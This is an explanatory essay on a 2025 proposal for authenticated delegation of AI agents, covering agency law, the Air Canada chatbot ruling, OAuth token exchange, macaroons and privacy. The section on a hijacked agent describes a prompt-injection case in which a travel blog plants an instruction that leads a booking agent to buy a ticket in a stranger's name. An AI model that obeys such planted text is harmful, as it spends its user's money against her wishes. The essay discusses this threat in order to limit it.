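The January 2025 paper proposes a design and reports no implementation or experiment. Its four use cases cover an agent that browses and makes payments, one that reads company data, one that runs commands on a remote computer, and a pair of agents that divide up a project. South and colleagues describe suitable credentials and limits for each, but report no data on how often a model drafts the wrong rule or how often users catch the mistake. MIT Media Lab's short project page, *Authenticated Delegation for AI Agents*, does not mention a prototype either. The new tokens lack the long track records of OAuth and OpenID Connect.

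A revised version, *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It recast the proposal as an argument that agents need authenticated delegation. Hardjono was still the third author, but Dazza Greenwood was no longer listed, leaving seven authors. The definitions of the tokens, the distinction between tasks and resources, and most of the discussion of weaknesses moved to appendices. The paper kept both accounts of who issues the delegation token.

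OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, stored users' logins as cookies. In the new text, South and colleagues argued that this made it hard for users to revoke access, control permissions or review what the agent had done. They also noted that other developers had begun building prototypes, some in response to the January paper. Most of these handled authentication and simple permissions but did little to identify individual agents.

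In a new section, South and colleagues considered possible objections that the proposal is too complex, that it would strengthen the large identity providers, and that small developers would prefer something simpler. They replied that even an imperfect system would improve security now and could be refined later. That is a good answer for something like a spending limit, which is useful as soon as one airline enforces it. It is less convincing on the power of large providers, because a system is hard to change once many websites have built it around a few companies.

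## Who answers for a delegated agent, and how others received the proposal

If the traveler's agent buys the ticket for May 21 instead of May 12, someone has to bear the cost. South and colleagues approach the question of who bears it through agency law, which sets out when an agent's acts bind the person it acts for, called the principal.

### Apparent authority

Human agents have actual authority to do what the principal has told them to do. Apparent authority covers acts that an outsider reasonably believes the principal has authorized, even if the principal never did. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that South and colleagues cite, the outsider's belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a company gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately tells him to spend no more than $5,000. If he orders $8,000 of furniture,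 the company probably has to pay, because the supplier knew about the title but not the limit.

This rule saves suppliers from investigating every buyer. South and colleagues concede that nobody knows how courts will adapt it to software, which has no intentions in the ordinary legal sense. They argue that verifiable grants of authority would reduce the need for the rule, because a website could check what a user authorized instead of relying on appearances.

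The claim holds for a $720 ticket. The airline can see the $600 limit in the traveler's delegation token, so if it sells the ticket anyway, it can hardly say it reasonably believed she had approved the price.

It fails for the May 21 ticket, because her token allowed that purchase. Apparent authority matters as much as before, and her signature is now the airline's best evidence that she appeared to authorize the purchase.

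If a thief takes over the traveler's account at the OpenID Provider and requests a token, the token's signature will be valid, but the traveler has done nothing to suggest that she approved. A court would probably look at the parties' contracts and at who was careless.

A credential supplies evidence of what authority someone granted, while law and contracts determine who pays. *Provable Authority* acknowledges that even its own, more detailed records do not guarantee how a court will allocate liability.

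South and colleagues also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted. It encourages the parties to a transaction to agree on security procedures. If one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of that error. South and colleagues compare authenticated delegation to such a procedure. The comparison works only if the airline and the traveler have agreed to use authenticated delegation, and the procedure wouldn't help with the May 21 ticket, which passed every check.

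The company that supplies the agent may also be at fault, but a delegation token names the user. Dazza Greenwood, a co-author of the January 2025 paper, writes in *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) that AI providers generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. A traveler who has to pay the airline may thus find it hard to recover the money from the company whose software made the mistake.

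### The Air Canada ruling

South and colleagues illustrate their argument with a ruling against Air Canada. They cite it in their reference list as *Patel v. Wong*, but the case number they give, 2024 BCCRT 149, is that of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to an answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website, passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

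Rivers based the decision on negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it must compensate a customer who loses money by reasonably relying on a careless, misleading statement. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and did not consider apparent authority.

A credential would have made no difference, because everyone knew whose chatbot it was and Moffatt had a screenshot proving what it had said. The case also differs from the traveler's because Air Canada's software misinformed a customer, while hers bought something from a company. The ruling is good support for holding companies to what their chatbots tell customers, but it offers little guidance on whether consumers must pay for their agents' mistakes. Air Canada invoked its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such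 terms could have protected the airline.

### Who has taken up the proposal

The most direct uptake has come from the paper's own authors through Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the consumer organization Consumer Reports to develop agents that act in their users' interests. Alex Pentland is its principal investigator, and Greenwood is on the team. The lab presents the January paper as part of the project's work on agent identity. According to the lab's *Loyal Agents*, the team is preparing a proposal on delegated authority for standardization and pilots. Google, OpenAI, Visa and the OpenID Foundation sent representatives to a related meeting in spring 2025 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), though attendance does not commit a company to the design.

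The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. Tobin South was its lead editor, and Greenwood and Pentland were among its authors. South (2025) cites the January paper in arguing that agents should carry explicit delegations instead of impersonating users. The whitepaper is a survey and an agenda, so it does not make the proposal a standard. It also recommends a single access token that names both the user and the agent, rather than the separate delegation token in the January paper.

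South's whitepaper is also more cautious about existing technology than the January paper, which said its approach "facilitates immediate deployment". According to the whitepaper, OAuth works well when one organization controls both the agent and its tools, but may fall short when an agent operates across organizations or keeps working long after its user has left.

Hardjono is not among the whitepaper's authors or named contributors. The January paper cites his 2019 article when it suggests UMA for people with several agents. Neither document attributes any other view on AI agents to him individually.

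The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the same subject in February 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project on how organizations should identify and control agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) answered a separate NIST request for information about AI agents, and some of its answers built on the whitepaper. The January paper may therefore have reached NIST through the whitepaper.

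An April 2026 IETF draft by Karl McGuinness proposes a common way for OAuth tokens to identify an agent and the person behind it. It is an individual submission, so it has no official standing. Specialists had been working on delegation in OAuth for years before the January paper, so the shared subject is not evidence that NIST or McGuinness drew on that paper.

Five executives of ChainIT, a company with its own payment-authorization system, wrote *Provable Authority*, which cites the January paper as related work. None of them worked on the January paper, and ChainIT did not adopt the tokens proposed there.

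### A hijacked agent with a valid credential

A credential can show which agent is making a request and for whom, but not what the agent intends. Suppose the traveler's agent reads a travel blog in which an attacker has planted an instruction to buy a $590 ticket in a stranger's name. The agent is genuine, its delegation is current and the price is under the limit, so the airline accepts the purchase.

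The best reply is that a credential can still cap the damage. If a token allows at most *n* purchases of up to *L* dollars each, then:

Maximum loss = *n* × *L*

The traveler's token set no limit on the number of operations, *n*, so an attacker could keep buying tickets until the token expired. A single-use token would have limited the loss to $600. South recommends limiting the number of operations because a user's decision to revoke access may take effect too late.

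Another option is for the user to approve the actual purchase. According to the whitepaper for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs one record of her instructions and another of the final shopping cart. The traveler could then notice the stranger's name. But for tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can create the second record itself if the purchase meets her conditions, and a fraudulent purchase could meet them too.

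*Provable Authority* adds several checks to the 2025 design. In its main example, a finance director named Jane lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time. Before a payment goes through, the system checks:

- that the company's current rules still give Jane the power to delegate this authority
- that its information about revoked permissions is recent enough
- that everyone whose approval the payment requires has approved it
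- that the payment order matches the transaction they approved

The January design lets a website look up whether a user has revoked a delegation, but it doesn't specify how recent the answer must be. *Provable Authority* sets a limit:

Current time − time of last status report ≤ min(risk limit, policy limit)

If the risk limit is ten minutes and the company's policy limit is five, a seven-minute-old report is too old, and the system must request a new one.

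The system matches a payment with its approval by computing a hash of the payer, payee, amount, destination account and other details. Suppose Jane and a second person must approve the agent's proposal to pay a new vendor $50,000. If someone changes the account number after Jane approves, the hash changes and her approval no longer counts. The agent never has unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

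These checks would stop a hijacked agent from paying a new vendor on its own, but they might not stop it from paying a fake $3,000 invoice from an approved vendor. *Provable Authority* lists remaining risks, including a compromised agent that can still use its key and a deceived approver. It describes an architecture and worked examples but reports no results from a deployment.

### Agents that present no credential

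Some agents work through a browser in which the user has already logged in, so their actions reach the website as part of her normal session. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. A website can check a delegation token only if the agent presents one, and developers have little reason to make their agents do so if websites respond by blocking those agents.

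Supporters of credentials can reply that websites could reward agents for identifying themselves. South and colleagues suggest using robots.txt, the file where a site lists which pages bots may visit, to direct agents to a page built for them. Agents can ignore the file, so this helps only with cooperative ones. A site could also give identified agents more access than anonymous ones.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can verify which company's platform they come from. Cloudflare and Vercel, which host and protect many websites, are among the companies working on it. The airline could use it to verify that a known company runs the agent, but not that the traveler had authorized a $600 purchase, so the agent would still need a delegation token.

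This arrangement has a drawback for the open web. Small developers and people who run agents on their own computers might find it harder than large companies do to get their agents recognized. Sites that restrict anonymous visitors could also shut out people as well as agents.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the traveler's agent asks another company's agent to book her hotel. The hotel may see only the second agent and have no way to verify that she approved the booking. If the first agent instead hands over its own token, the second agent could also buy plane tickets.

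In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed that agents define permissions in words. In their example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request for financial data and a description of what the accounting agent may do. The accounting agent replies with a more precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, which the user or the first agent approves. This creates a useful record, but the accounting agent interprets its own limits, and the database receives no token for checking them.

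OAuth already had a more direct tool, which the January paper does not cite. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how an application can trade one token for another at an authorization server. They distinguish two kinds of result:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| User named in the token | Traveler | Traveler |
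| Acting party named in the token | None | Hotel agent |
| What the hotel can tell | The request appears to come from the traveler | The hotel agent is acting for the traveler |

The "act" (actor) field identifies who is acting. It can contain another "act" field for the previous agent in the chain, so a log can show that the travel agent passed the job to the hotel agent. But under the standard, the hotel must base its decision only on the user and the current agent. The record of earlier agents is for information only. A separate field, "may_act", can specify in advance who is allowed to act for the user.

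The server can issue a narrower token at each exchange, but it must be available every time and trust whoever issued the original. Different kinds of OAuth token also lack a consistent way to describe these relationships. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to provide one.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting a server. They use a keyed hash *F*, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose a booking site with a secret key *K* issues the travel agent a token with a $600 limit, and the travel agent adds a limit for the hotel agent:

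*s*₀ = *F*(*K*, token identifier)

*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, "no more than $600")

*s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, "hotels only, no more than $200")

The travel agent keeps *s*₁ and passes on *s*₂ with the list of limits. The hotel agent can add further limits by using *s*₂ as the next key. To remove the $200 limit it would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. The booking site knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that the list is intact. The final permission is whatever satisfies every limit:

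Final permission = original permission ∩ limit 1 ∩ limit 2

Authority can never grow as it passes from one agent to the next, but total spending can still exceed the budget. The travel agent could give four hotel agents $200 each out of a $600 budget, and every token would be valid. Preventing this requires a shared running total, such as the one in *Provable Authority*. A basic macaroon also doesn't record which agent added a limit, so it complements the "act" field but cannot replace it.

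Revocation is also harder. If the traveler cancels the first agent's access, the hotel agent's token may keep working because no server kept track of it. South calls the problem largely unsolved and points to standards in development for broadcasting cancellations between services.

Page, Mitwicki and Pietrus (2026), in *From Newtonian to Relativistic IAM*, question the reliance on identity providers altogether, because an agent may exist for only one task and its authority may change faster than any provider can update its records. They want each person or organization at the start of a chain to control the records that define its identity, so that others can verify those records without asking a central authority. This is a good argument for long chains across countries and institutions, but it matters less for an ordinary ticket purchase, where the airline and the traveler's provider can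 simply exchange messages. Page and colleagues present their approach as an extension of existing systems.

Chains can also begin with more than one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because its owner can, and it may reveal them to colleagues who can't. To be safe, it should use only information that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, but no widely used standard supports this. The January design links each delegation to one user, so it does not address the problem either.

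### Identifying the agent exposes the user

A record that makes someone answerable for an agent can also reveal what that person does. OpenID Providers can already track logins, and agent credentials would give websites more to collect. A delegation token may include a summary of the agent's goal, so an airline that needed to know only the passenger's price limit could learn that the passenger was traveling for cancer treatment.

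Leaving out her name might not protect her. South and colleagues' appendix describes global identifiers that would make an agent recognizable anywhere on the internet. If an agent works for only one person, its identifier effectively identifies her too. Two websites could compare records and discover that the same agent had booked a flight and made a clinic appointment.

South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for different parts of a person's life, such as work and home. This would keep personal errands hidden from an employer's systems, as long as the credentials shared no identifier. South also points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it may access medical records without disclosing whose agent it is. Combining such proofs with current identity standards and legal requirements is still difficult.

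Hiding a user's name makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an agent's actions. If an agent damages a hotel's booking system, the hotel needs to find out who sent it. A provider could keep the user's name secret and release it only in a dispute, but the user would then have to trust the provider to keep the secret and apply the disclosure rules fairly.
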